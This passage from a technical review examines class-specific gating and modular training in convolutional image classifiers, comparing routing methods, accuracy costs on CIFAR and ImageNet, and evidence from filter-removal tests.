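To get a yes-or-no choice, the method uses Gumbel-Softmax with a straight-through gradient. It adds random noise to the gate's scores for running and skipping the layer, then picks the larger total. If the scores are 1.2 for running and 0.2 for skipping, the layer runs 73% of the time, because Gumbel noise makes the chance of each outcome equal to its softmax probability. If the noise adds 0.1 to the first score and 1.5 to the second, the totals are 1.3 and 1.7, and the image skips the layer. Training computes the gradients as if the gate's output were the softmax probability of running, calculated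 from the noisy totals, which is 0.40 here at a temperature of 1. Veit and Belongie found that without noise the gates quickly settled into always running or always skipping.

Veit and Belongie also tried a soft gate that multiplies the layer's output by the fraction itself, and its routes were less specific to categories. In a later version of the paper, they suggest that soft gates are less accurate because some signal always gets through, even from irrelevant layers. This could also explain the weaker separation, since later layers can amplify a weak signal.

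The loss adds a budget term to the classification error:

$$L_{target} = \sum_l (\bar z_l - t)^2$$

Here $\bar z_l$ is the share of images in the batch for which layer $l$ runs, and $t$ is a target such as 0.5. With that target and a batch of two birds and two cars, the term is zero whether the layer runs for both birds or for one bird and one car. The budget therefore limits how often a layer runs without determining which images use it. If the layer ends up running mainly for birds, this must be because specialising in birds reduced the classification error.

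### Why a budget can leave the gates fixed

Other methods, such as GaterNet from *You Look Twice* (2018), penalise the number of open gates. GaterNet uses a second network to compute the gates for the main network's filters. In a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, only 1,567 of the 7,200 gates (22%) changed between test images. The rest were either always open or always closed.

The clearest evidence that a budget is not enough comes from Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*. Their gates select individual filters for each image, and their loss has a term that maximises the mutual information between the selection and an "attribute" of the image. This sounds like a way to discover routes without class labels, but the attribute they use is the class label. For each layer $l$, a small classifier $Q_l$ tries to predict the class $y$ from the gates $z^l$ alone,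 and training minimises

$$L_{mi} = -\sum_l \log Q_l(y \mid z^l)$$

These gates need no label at prediction time, but training explicitly pushes them to encode the class. Li and colleagues also trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 without this term, which shows what the gates do when nothing asks them to separate classes:

| Terms added to the classification loss | Filters that depend on the image | Always off | Always on |
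|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30% | 13.25% | 86.45% |
| Budget | 0.24% | 59.60% | 40.16% |
| Budget and matching | 0.00% | 15.22% | 84.78% |
| Budget and class | 29.00% | 32.55% | 38.45% |
| All three | 30.27% | 35.24% | 34.49% |

The matching term pushes the filters' average responses towards the pattern of the gates, so filters with closed gates respond weakly. With only a budget, the network permanently switched off 60% of its filters and used nearly all the rest on every image, so it became a smaller ordinary network. The class term raised the share of image-dependent filters about a hundredfold.

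Gates can encode the class without dedicating any filter to it. Five gates have ten possible pairs. If each CIFAR-10 class opens a different pair, a linear classifier can identify the class perfectly from the gates, yet each gate is open for four of the ten classes. Mutual information between the route and the class can therefore be high even when several classes share each filter.

Labels are not the only way to make gates vary. Ehteshami Bejnordi, Blankevoort and Welling (2019), in *Batch-Shaping for Learning Conditional Channel Gated Networks*, noticed that many of their gates became permanently on or off within a few epochs. They added a loss that compares each gate's values across a batch with a chosen distribution. If $x^*_1, \dots, x^*_N$ are the gate's values for $N$ images in increasing order, and $F(x)$ is the share of the chosen distribution that lies below $x$, the loss is

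$$L_{shape} = \lambda\, \operatorname{mean}_i \Big(F(x^*_i) - \tfrac{i}{N+1}\Big)^2$$

The target distribution has most of its weight near 0 and 1 and an average of 0.6. A gate that is 0.9 for every image fits it badly, while one that is nearly closed for 40% of the images and nearly open for the rest fits it well. The loss for matching it is strong at first and fades out before a budget is introduced.

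Two ResNet-34s trained on ImageNet, one with the shaping loss and one without, each had about 60% of their gates closed on average. With the loss, most gates opened for some images and closed for others. Without it, many gates stayed closed for every image. The shaping loss uses no labels, so it pushes gates to vary between images without specifying which images they should separate.

### Animals, man-made objects and difficult images

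Veit and Belongie's gates do vary, perhaps because their budget applies to each layer separately, so permanently closing some layers can't offset running others all the time. On ImageNet, Veit and Belongie plotted how often each layer ran for each of the 1,000 classes. Animals and man-made objects used clearly different layers, while birds, mammals and reptiles differed less from one another. Use of the early layers hardly differed between classes. Some layers, including the last ones and those that shrink the channels, ran for every image.

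This is evidence that the gates separate broad categories, but it is mostly visual. Veit and Belongie don't measure how well an image's route identifies its class, or report what happens when an image of a bird follows a route typical of furniture.

GaterNet's routes seem to follow individual classes more closely. When *You Look Twice* plotted the gate patterns of the CIFAR-10 test images in two dimensions, images of the same class tended to lie together, though the classes were far from completely separated. However, the gating network had already learned to classify CIFAR-10 before it was used for gating, so some of the clustering could be left over from that earlier training. A gating network with random starting weights would be a better test, but *You Look Twice* always starts from pretrained ones.

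The clusters also make GaterNet's routes look more different than they are. The image with the most open gates had 5,506, and at most 1,567 of those could be gates that open for some images and not others. So at least 3,939 gates were open for every image. These make up over 70% of any route, and the clusters reflect differences in the rest.

Similar classes also separate later than dissimilar ones in Li and colleagues' networks, where the class term applies to nearly every layer. They checked whether the gate patterns for images from eight categories formed distinct groups at each layer of VGG-16. Animals and man-made objects shared a route until the seventh convolutional layer, and dog breeds shared one until the ninth. So the early gates did not separate these classes even though the class term applied to them directly.

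Individual gates may follow parts of objects instead of classes. When Li and colleagues covered the wheels in a photograph of a car, three filters in the twelfth layer switched off. One of them also switched off when they covered the wheels of bikes and motorcycles, so calling it a car filter would be misleading, even if it is open for most cars. Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues similarly found a gate that opened for large creatures in water, but they looked only at rarely open gates, which are the most likely to be specific.

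Routes can also differ within a class. *BlockDrop* (2017) trains a separate network to choose which blocks of layers in a ResNet to run, rewarding it for correct predictions that use few blocks. On ImageNet, piles of oranges, close-ups of oranges and slices of orange took three different routes. These are selected examples, but they show why it may be wrong to expect one route per class. Slices and piles look different, and the network can use different features to recognise each.

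The difficulty of an image also influences the gates. With a target of 0.4, Veit and Belongie's 50-layer network ran an average of 10.8 of its 16 gated layers, and images of birds used about one layer fewer than images of consumer goods. Within categories such as birds and dogs, the images with the shortest routes showed the object clearly, while those with the longest often showed small or partly hidden objects. BlockDrop's routes varied much more. Before the final joint training, its 110-layer network used about 20 of 54 blocks on average for CIFAR-10, but nearly 15% of images used fewer than ten. In GaterNet, the number of open gates ranged only from 5,380 to 5,506, so difficult images used hardly more filters than easy ones.

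A rough comparison in BlockDrop also shows that most of its accuracy was available without choosing a separate route for each image. After joint training, BlockDrop scored 93.6% on CIFAR-10 with an average of 16.9 blocks. A network that used the same 17 blocks for every image, spread evenly through its depth, scored 92.7%.

### Branches and experts

A gate can also select among larger parallel parts of the network instead of filters or layers. In this design, called a mixture of experts, each expert is a small network, and the gate picks a few of them for each image and combines their outputs. It differs from filter gating mainly in scale. *Deep Mixture of Experts via Shallow Embedding* (2018) shows that gating the channels entering a convolutional layer is mathematically equivalent to a mixture in which every channel is an expert.

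With experts, the usual failure is that the gate sends most images to the same few. Mullapudi, Mark and colleagues (2018), in *HydraNets*, saw this happen. Branches that received more images early in training learned more useful features, so the gate favoured them further, and the others never caught up. The standard remedy is a balance term. If $g(i,b)$ is the gate's score for sending image $i$ to branch $b$, their version is

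$$L_{bal} = \lambda \sum_b \Big(\sum_i g(i,b)\Big)^2$$

With four images, two branches and scores of 0 or 1, this term is $16\lambda$ if every image goes to one branch and $8\lambda$ if two go to each. Like Veit and Belongie's budget, it has the same value whichever two images share a branch.

Collapse is not inevitable. Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Behavior of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Layers in CNN-based Semantic Segmentation*, put experts into six networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and routed each patch of the image separately. With two experts per patch, one network (PSPNet) scored 70.4% without a balance term and 75.5% to 76.3% with one, depending on the version. Another, DeepLabv3+, scored 77.7% without one and slightly less with any of the three versions. (The score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions.)

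Mullapudi and colleagues decided not to let the gate find its own groups. They take an already trained classifier, average its features for each class, and cluster the averages into equal groups of similar classes. Each group gets a branch, and the gate learns to predict the group from the image. HydraNets therefore do use class information to set the routes, although the information concerns groups instead of single classes. For ImageNet, they used 50 branches for 20 classes each, and ran five branches per image. They also tried other ways of training the gate:

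| How the gate learned to choose branches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the overall classification error | 61.50% |
| From the overall error, with a balance term | 63.17% |
| From random groups of classes | 63.07% |
| From groups of similar classes | 64.40% |
| No gate, with all 50 branches running | 66.21% |

A gate that learned its own division of the images gave about the same accuracy as one trained on random groups of classes, and 1.2 points less than one trained on groups of similar classes. This suggests that the gate did not learn an especially useful grouping. But this evidence is indirect, because Mullapudi and colleagues don't report which classes that gate sent to each branch.

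Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) do report this in *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, and they found much closer links between experts and individual classes. They attached eight experts to a ResNet-18 and trained it on CIFAR-10. The training objective included a term to balance load across the experts but did not reward separating classes. Most experts became strongly associated with one or two classes, while one or two experts served many. Each image used two experts, so if all images of a class used the same pair and the load were perfectly even, each expert would serve 2.5 of the ten classes.

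However, their experts are small dense classifiers that come after all the convolutional layers, and the gate reads the same 512 features as the experts. The network has largely separated the classes by that point, since it classifies the image from these features, and a gate there can easily produce class-specific routes. All the experts share the convolutional filters below, so the result doesn't show that any filter serves a particular class.

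### Naming a route after training

All these networks also run their gates on new images, so a closed gate removes a filter or a layer from the computation. CSG uses its gates only in training and classifies new images with every filter open. But the CSG gate matrix has a row for each class, such as planes, while the learned gates in the other networks have no class labels. Researchers have to infer what each of those gates means from the images that open it.

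In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained convolutional networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts. They used no class labels, not even to measure classification error, and instead trained the networks to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. A balance term kept all the experts in use. Most experts received mainly animals or mainly inanimate objects, and this division reappeared across ten independent training runs for each number of experts. The split that Veit and Belongie found may therefore come more from how animals and objects look than from the labels.

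Judging by the routes, experts seemed to specialise in categories such as trucks, birds or planes. Tangtartharakul and Storrs then bypassed the gate, sent every image through every expert and looked for the strongest responses. With THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object, one expert responded most strongly to grainy, finely detailed images. The same expert had appeared to respond most strongly to deer in STL-10, which has only ten classes, because the deer photographs had a lot of that texture.

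They also tried to predict the gate scores and the strength of the experts' responses from 66 properties, such as "animal-related" or "metallic", which other researchers had derived from human judgements of similarity. In the four-expert network, the properties explained 42% to 54% of the variation in the gate scores but only 13% to 20% of the variation in the responses. For one expert, "animal-related" best predicted the gate score, while "fine-grained pattern" best predicted the response. Since the properties explained so little of the variation in the responses, even "fine-grained pattern" is an incomplete description of what that expert responds to.

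The experts also separated the categories about equally well, despite receiving different mixes of them. An expert that receives most of the animals may therefore not be the only one that could process them. Routing statistics can't show whether the network needs that expert to recognise animals, but testing the network with the expert removed would.

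## What does dedicating filters cost in accuracy?

On datasets with ten classes or fewer, most of the methods described so far come within about two percentage points of the accuracy of standard training, and some match it. With 100 classes or more, losses of 2 to 14 points are common, and some networks keep their accuracy only because their filters hardly separate the classes. In a controlled experiment, networks lost accuracy whenever training pushed their filters to be more class-selective, even slightly.

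### Turning selectivity up and down

Leavitt and Morcos added the class selectivity index to the loss with an adjustable weight $\alpha$:

$$L = L_{CE} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \operatorname{mean}_{l}\ \operatorname{mean}_{k\,\in\, l}\ SI_k$$

Here $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\mu_{SI}$ averages the index over the filters $k$ in each layer $l$ and then over the layers. Suppose one layer has two filters with indices of 0.2 and 0.4, and the next has four filters at 0.6. The layer averages are 0.3 and 0.6, so $\mu_{SI}$ is 0.45. Averaging over all six filters at once would give 0.5, because the larger layer would count for more. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity, a negative one penalises it, and zero gives standard training. The output layer is exempt because its units have to be class-selective.

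The main experiment used ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with small images and 200 classes. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different random starting points at each setting of $\alpha$. Standard training gave an average index of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With $\alpha$ at −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%, the best result. At −3, the index was 0.12 and accuracy had returned to the standard level, and it kept falling as the penalty grew stronger. Every positive setting lowered accuracy, which fell to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$.

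The drop to 25% is less striking because the loss at that setting favours giving up a lot of accuracy for selectivity. Raising the average index from 0.35 to 1 would lower the loss by 3.25, while a network that guesses among 200 classes has a classification loss of only 5.3. The statistically significant drop in accuracy at the weakest setting, 0.1, is harder to explain this way, because perfect selectivity would lower the loss there by at most 0.065.

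On CIFAR-10, lowering selectivity didn't improve accuracy, but it did little harm. Reducing ResNet-20's average selectivity by 60% had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by about 95% lowered accuracy by 2 points. In VGG-16, cutting the index to a fifth of its original value lowered accuracy by half a point. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in both networks, so that part of the finding is the more general one.

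Leavitt and Morcos also tested some less interesting explanations for the lost accuracy. In ResNet-20, rewarding selectivity left more filters permanently at zero, which effectively makes the network smaller. They prevented this by replacing the function that sets negative values to zero with one that only shrinks them, and accuracy still collapsed. A filter can also have a high selectivity index because it responds to almost no images. But at $\alpha = 0.7$, where ResNet-20 had already lost 5 points of accuracy, most of its filters still responded to over 80% of the images.

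Training could also satisfy the penalty on selectivity by moving class information from single filters to combinations of filters. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity index. Stronger penalties made these combinations less selective on average, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the best combinations were about equally selective at every setting. Class information apparently has to be easy to extract that close to the output, whether or not it is in individual filters.

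### Selectivity in the first epochs

If networks don't need class-selective filters, it is odd that standard training produces them. Leavitt and Morcos both worked on a later study of this question, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, which followed ResNet-50 through its training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's stages of layers during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the first three stages but stayed high in the last.

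The researchers then applied a strong penalty on selectivity ($\alpha = -20$) to the first three stages. Accuracy was clearly lower when the penalty was present from the start, and it had not recovered after 60 epochs. It hardly fell if the penalty began after one epoch or later. This suggests that early selectivity helps a network get started. But it isn't essential even then, because a network penalized for only its first four epochs had caught up by epoch 20. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also lowered accuracy, so ordinary training seems to produce about the right amount.

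The researchers suspect that the first selective filters are crude shortcuts. Early in training, the outputs of early and late layers are very similar, as they would be in a nearly linear network. Late layers could simply pass on the class information that early layers have extracted. These shortcuts become unnecessary once the network has learned better features.

In the first three stages, removing random channels did more damage throughout training than removing the most selective ones, but in the last stage, removing the selective channels did more damage. CSG and PICNN both dedicate filters in the last convolutional layer, where standard networks already depend on selective filters.

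Some methods may also lose less accuracy because their gates take effect only after the early phase of training. PICNN starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and on PASCAL VOC, CSG starts from pretrained weights and adds ten standard epochs. This can't be the whole explanation, because CSG also matched standard training on CIFAR-10, where it started from random weights.

### Each method against its own baseline

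The table compares each method with a standard network from the same paper. Accuracies in different rows are not comparable because the networks, starting weights and training settings differ.

| Method | Network | Dataset | Classes | Standard | With method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSG | ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.69% | 91.92% | +0.23 |
| CSG | ResNet-152 | PASCAL VOC | 6 | 84.47% | 85.18% | +0.71 |
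| CSG | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 1,000 | 69.76% | 67.84% | −1.92 |
| PICNN | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.2% | 95.1% | −0.1 |
| PICNN | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.5% | 72.4% | −3.1 |
| PICNN | ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 61.9% | 55.5% | −6.4 |
| MwT | VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.29% | 90.86% | −1.43 |
| MwT | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.39% | 91.59% | −1.80 |
| MODA | VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.62% | 91.86% | −0.76 |
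| MODA | VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 69.46% | 70.11% | +0.65 |
| MODA | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.37% | 90.94% | −2.43 |
| MODA | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 72.82% | 70.79% | −2.03 |

The methods with fixed class tables, such as label-consistent neurons and MC-Loss, are missing because they were designed mostly to raise accuracy, and usually did.

CSG's gain on CIFAR-10 is 23 of the 10,000 test images. An accuracy of 92% measured on that many images has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the gain is too small to show that either network is better. In an appendix on adversarial attacks, Liang and colleagues give accuracies of 88.0% and 88.9% for what they describe as the same standard and CSG networks. CSG is slightly ahead both times, but the two figures for the standard network differ by an unexplained 3.7 points, far more than the gap between the networks. The comparison on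 PASCAL VOC is uneven because the researchers froze more of the pretrained layers in the CSG network than in the standard one.

The broadest evidence for small numbers of classes comes from PICNN, and it shows no overall sign of lost accuracy. Guo and colleagues made 22 comparisons on datasets with six or ten classes, using ten different architectures. PICNN was more accurate in 13, equally accurate in one and less accurate in eight, with an average gain of 0.35 points. The largest gain (3.7 points) and the largest loss (1.7 points) both came from PASCAL VOC, the smallest of the three datasets.

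MwT reduces accuracy, though only slightly in the original paper. Qi and colleagues report an average loss of 1.05 percentage points for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 1.13 points for two other networks, SimCNN and ResCNN. Using CNNSplitter to divide SimCNN and ResCNN after standard training lowered accuracy by 2.89 points. So if someone needs modules anyway, training for them loses less accuracy than dividing a trained network.

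MODA's effect on accuracy depends on the network. Ngo and colleagues tested 15 combinations of network and dataset, and accuracy fell by about a quarter of a point on average. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 accounts for most of the drop, and none of the other 13 combinations changed by more than 0.8 points. The two larger losses are unlikely to be due to chance, because accuracy varied by about 0.2 points or less between runs. Simply having too few weights doesn't explain them, because MobileNet has 3.3 million weights to ResNet-18's 11.2 million, yet it lost 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and gained half a point on CIFAR-100.

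### The rerun of CSG

CSG's worst result comes from the rerun by Guo and colleagues, where its network reached 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% for standard training. It lost less than one percentage point on the other two datasets, with 78.1% against 78.2% on PASCAL VOC and 88.8% against 89.5% on STL-10. CSG also lowered the mutual information score on all three datasets, so it failed to make the filters more informative even where accuracy barely changed.

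The gated path did even worse, correctly classifying only 50.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 37.3% of STL-10 images. Standard networks restricted to a random group of filters scored 58.8% and 77.8%. CSG trains the gated path directly, and its gates reveal the true label, so high accuracy on this path should be easy to reach. Unless Guo and colleagues evaluated the gates differently from how CSG trains them, the rerun failed at CSG's training objective.

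Guo and colleagues' training settings differed from the original ones, which may explain the poor result. By default, Guo and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. Liang and colleagues also used Adam when they started from pretrained weights, but with a rate 100 times lower in the standard epochs. Guo and colleagues don't say how they alternated the two paths or what cap they put on the gates.

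The rerun is therefore weak evidence that CSG lowers accuracy by 12 points, and better evidence that CSG needs careful tuning on a new network.

### Why more classes may cost more

A layer can distinguish more classes than it has filters, but only if the classes share them. If each class has its own filter, 512 filters can serve at most 512 classes. If each class instead uses a pair of filters and the pairs may overlap, the same filters form 130,816 pairs. Dedicating filters gives up most of these combinations, which hardly matters with ten classes but could with 1,000.

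On ImageNet, CSG's total gate mass was only about 0.8 per class. A class needs a mass of 1 for one fully open filter, so even allowing for rounding in the published density, at least 150 of the 1,000 classes had no fully open filter. Accuracy still fell by only 1.9 points, probably because CSG classifies new images with every filter open and trains that way in two of every three epochs.

PICNN lost 3.1 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 6.4 on Tiny ImageNet. It is hard to establish whether it was short of filters. Guo and colleagues state a general setting of 12.8 filters per class, which gives the 128 filters they used for CIFAR-10. The same ratio would require 1,280 filters for CIFAR-100 and 2,560 for Tiny ImageNet, but they don't report how many they used for either. An unmodified ResNet-18 has 512 filters in its last layer, which would leave 5.1 per class for CIFAR-100 and 2.6 for Tiny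 ImageNet. One of their illustrations shows a layer of 20 filters for six classes, so they didn't apply the ratio everywhere. If they did keep it for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the losses occurred without any shortage of filters in the gated layer.

Two other explanations are possible, though neither fits well by itself. One is that a dedicated filter learns mainly from its own class, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. But STL-10 also has 500 per class, and PICNN lost no accuracy there on average. The other is that PICNN chooses its gates using the network's own prediction, so a less accurate network opens the wrong filters more often and trains them on the wrong images. But AlexNet was only 64.6% accurate on STL-10, and PICNN lowered its accuracy by just 0.1 points. Both problems could still get worse when there are many classes to confuse.

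MwT shows the clearest increase in cost, in the reruns by Ngo and colleagues:

| Dataset | VGG-16, change with MwT | ResNet-18, change with MwT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −2.1 | −2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | −7.0 | −12.8 |
| ImageNet, 100 random classes | −13.7 | −8.1 |
| ImageNet, 100 dog breeds | −12.9 | −5.4 |

This rerun is more credible than the rerun of CSG because its accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 are close to the 1.4 and 1.8 points in the original paper. If similar classes were the problem, separating 100 breeds of dog should reduce accuracy more than separating 100 random classes, but in this rerun it reduced accuracy slightly less with both networks.

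On MobileNet, MwT lowered average accuracy by about 60 points on each ImageNet subset, probably because most runs failed to train at all, and not because separating classes consistently loses that much accuracy. With random classes, accuracy averaged 23.5% with a standard deviation of 39.0 over three runs. Two runs stuck at 1%, which is chance for 100 classes, and one at 68.5% would give exactly those figures. The results for dog breeds fit the same pattern, with the third run at about 57%. But MobileNet also lost 36 points on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of only 5.3 over five runs, so MwT can reduce accuracy substantially even with ten classes.

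Small batches could contribute to MwT's drops in accuracy. The cohesion loss compares images of the same class, and in a batch of 128 images from 100 classes, only about 37 classes have two or more images. Such a batch has about 81 same-class pairs on average, a tenth as many as with ten classes. But MODA compares pairs in the same way with the same batch size, and its accuracy fell by at most 2.0 points with 100 classes.

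MODA may lose less accuracy than MwT because it separates the classes less. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, MODA's average module kept 23% of the weights, while MwT's kept 3% and accuracy fell by 12.8 points. On the 100 random ImageNet classes, MODA lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.3 points, but any two modules shared nearly the whole network, so this is little evidence of how much separation lowers accuracy. Ngo and colleagues also found that giving more weight to MODA's dispersion loss, which pushes classes apart, lowers accuracy. Neither group of researchers compared the methods at the same degree of separation, which a fair comparison would require.

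### Accuracy after the modules are cut out

The accuracy losses above are for complete networks, but modules meant for reuse must also work after the rest of the network is removed. Ngo and colleagues assembled modules into classifiers for subsets of the original classes and tested them without retraining. The baseline is the full standard network, tested on the same subsets.

| Method, with VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 subsets | CIFAR-100 subsets |
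|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| MODA | 94.5% | 78.2% |
| MwT | 47.9% | 6.8% |
| GradSplitter | 94.7% | 47.3% |

GradSplitter searches an already trained standard network for each class's filters. It did as well as MODA with ten classes but far worse with 100, so training a network to separate classes seems to help mainly when there are many of them.

MwT is designed to be used with retraining. Qi and colleagues add a new output layer and fine-tune the assembled classifier for about five epochs. After fine-tuning, two-class classifiers matched the standard network's accuracy of 99.25%, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 points across all subset sizes. Each new combination of classes requires a short training run and access to the original images.

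### Why did rewarding selectivity hurt so much more?

Leavitt and Morcos found that any extra selectivity lowers accuracy, while CSG and PICNN dedicate filters to ten classes without lowering it. The choice of layers may affect the size of the drop, but it doesn't resolve this conflict. CSG and PICNN constrain a single late layer, where selectivity is naturally high, but when Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity only in the last three layers, accuracy still dropped immediately in both networks they tested. MwT and MODA apply their losses throughout the network, yet with ten classes they lower the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 by at most 2.4 points.

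Sharing doesn't resolve it either. If a filter responds equally to $m$ of $C$ classes and to no others, its index is

$$SI = \frac{C - m}{C + m - 2}$$

On Tiny ImageNet, a filter shared by 20 of the 200 classes would have a selectivity score of 0.83, far above the average of 0.35 in a standard network. Similar classes could therefore share filters and still earn a high reward for selectivity, but accuracy fell anyway. On CIFAR-10, CSG's gates allowed essentially no sharing, yet accuracy held up.

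It probably matters more that CSG and PICNN make their predictions with all filters open. Nothing in their standard path penalises a plane filter for responding to ships, so the classifier can still use that response. Leavitt and Morcos also predict with all filters open, but their reward acts directly on the channels that the classifier uses. PICNN's results give an idea of how much the open path helps:

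| Dataset | Standard network | PICNN, all filters open | PICNN, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.5% | 72.4% | 70.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 61.9% | 55.5% | 51.4% |

Predicting through the gates, so that predictions depend only on a class's own filters, would raise the total accuracy loss to 4.8 and 10.5 points on the two larger datasets.

The training objectives also differ. The selectivity index doesn't measure whether a filter is useful for classification. All 64 filters in a layer could respond only to planes and score a perfect 1, although they would contain no information for telling the other nine classes apart. Only the ordinary classification loss discourages this. CSG and PICNN instead train each class's filters to be sufficient for recognising that class, so specialisation conflicts with classification less often. This seems the most plausible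 reason for the difference, but nobody has tested it by training the same network with each objective.

Part of the conflict may also come from how precisely each group measured accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks per setting, so they could detect very small losses. Ngo and colleagues averaged three to five runs, and the papers on CSG, PICNN and MwT don't state whether their classification accuracies come from more than one run. A loss of a quarter of a point on CIFAR-10 would be undetectable in a single run. Those papers also don't report the selectivity index of their networks. If CSG and PICNN make filters only slightly more selective by that measure, Leavitt and Morcos's results would also predict a small loss.

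## Are the routes clearer and more stable?

Dedicated filters usually reduce accuracy, so they should have some other benefit. Researchers make three claims for them: the network depends on a class's filters to recognise that class, those filters are enough to recognise it, and a person can learn something from looking at them. There is good evidence for the dependence, but the evidence that the filters are enough is more mixed, partly because the choice of filters can reveal the label. None of the main papers tests whether people understand the networks better. There is also very little evidence on whether routes stay the same between training runs or when an image changes slightly.

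### Does the network need a class's filters?

When Liang and colleagues removed the filters for planes, the CSG network stopped recognising planes, while the standard network still recognised them. Removing the filters for both planes and dogs gave a similar result. But they chose the standard network's filters by average response, not by learned gates. A filter can respond strongly to planes without helping much to distinguish them from ships, so the standard network may have kept the filters it depended on most.

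Guo and colleagues ran the removal test on more networks and datasets. A standard ResNet-18 still classified 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without a random group of filters. PICNN's ResNet-18 fell to 33.3% without the class's own filters. The table gives PICNN's accuracy before and after removal:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | PASCAL VOC | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.5% → 18.8% | 82.1% → 43.2% | 64.5% → 20.5% |
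| VGG-11 | 91.5% → 19.2% | 84.0% → 34.6% | 71.6% → 31.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.1% → 33.3% | 80.0% → 63.9% | 89.6% → 65.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.6% → 38.0% | 94.0% → 87.3% | 84.2% → 76.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 95.6% → 40.3% | 92.8% → 84.4% | 83.9% → 74.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.7% → 46.2% | 91.7% → 76.3% | 83.2% → 73.4% |

If the filters were perfectly dedicated, the remaining ones would output zero and the class scores would consist only of their fixed offsets. Every image would then get the same answer, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be 10%. AlexNet and VGG-11 come fairly close to this. ResNet-18 still gets a third of the images right, so its other filters must carry some information about the class.

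On the two smaller datasets, the newer networks depend much less on their groups. STL-10 has a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images, so 200 epochs allow only about a tenth as many weight updates to reorganise the pretrained filters. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because AlexNet and VGG-11 had just as few updates and still came to depend on their groups. Guo and colleagues suggest that DenseNet-121 does poorly because the connections between all its layers bring low-level features into the last one. That doesn't explain the results for MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, which lack these connections.

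A large number of classes does not seem to prevent clear routes. Removing a class's filters cut PICNN's accuracy from 72.4% to 13.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 55.5% to 8.2% on Tiny ImageNet.

However, a random group is a weak comparison, because standard networks also depend on some filters much more than others. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 224 filters. They gave each filter a primary class, the one it is most strongly associated with, and deleted eight filters with the same primary class. On images of that class that the network had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 61.7%. Deleting eight random filters lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. Part of the contrast between PICNN's 33% and the standard network's 95% could therefore come from comparing chosen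 filters with random ones. A fairer test would delete equal numbers of the standard network's most class-selective filters.

Deer were an exception, as deleting their filters did only 4.7 points more damage than deleting random ones. Chouman and colleagues counted 24 filters selective for deer and between 29 and 57 for each of the other classes. These counts add up to at least 285, which is more filters than the network has, so some filters must be selective for more than one class.

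When Guo and colleagues reran CSG, their results fell between these. A class lost 17 points on CIFAR-10, 12 on PASCAL VOC and 19 on STL-10 when its filters were removed. The network could still recognise the classes, unlike planes in the original experiment, but it clearly depended on the filters, even though its mutual information scores were lower than those of standard training.

### Are a class's filters enough?

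PICNN also does well on the keep-only test. Its ResNet-18 scored 94.8% on CIFAR-10 using only the filters for the class it had predicted, compared with 58.8% for a standard network using a random group of filters. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100 (70.7% against 3.9%) and Tiny ImageNet (51.4% against 1.0%). But these figures may overstate how much the filters can do by themselves, because PICNN's classifier could have learned to infer the class from which gates were open. The standard network's classifier was trained without gated channels, so it could not have learned this.

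Assembling modules avoids this problem. To build a classifier for cats and dogs, Ngo and colleagues merge the cat and dog modules, include each shared filter once, and keep only the scores for those two classes. Every image then runs through the same filters, so the choice of filters can't reveal its class. Without retraining, they tested classifiers for all 1,013 subsets of two or more CIFAR-10 classes and for a large random sample of CIFAR-100 subsets.

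With VGG-16, MODA's assembled classifiers came within one percentage point of the full standard network's accuracy on both datasets, while MwT's averaged 47.9% on CIFAR-10 and 6.8% on CIFAR-100. Guessing would average just over 20% on the CIFAR-10 subsets and about 4% on the CIFAR-100 subsets, which had up to 100 classes. MwT's classifiers were therefore clearly better than guessing on CIFAR-10 but hardly better on CIFAR-100.

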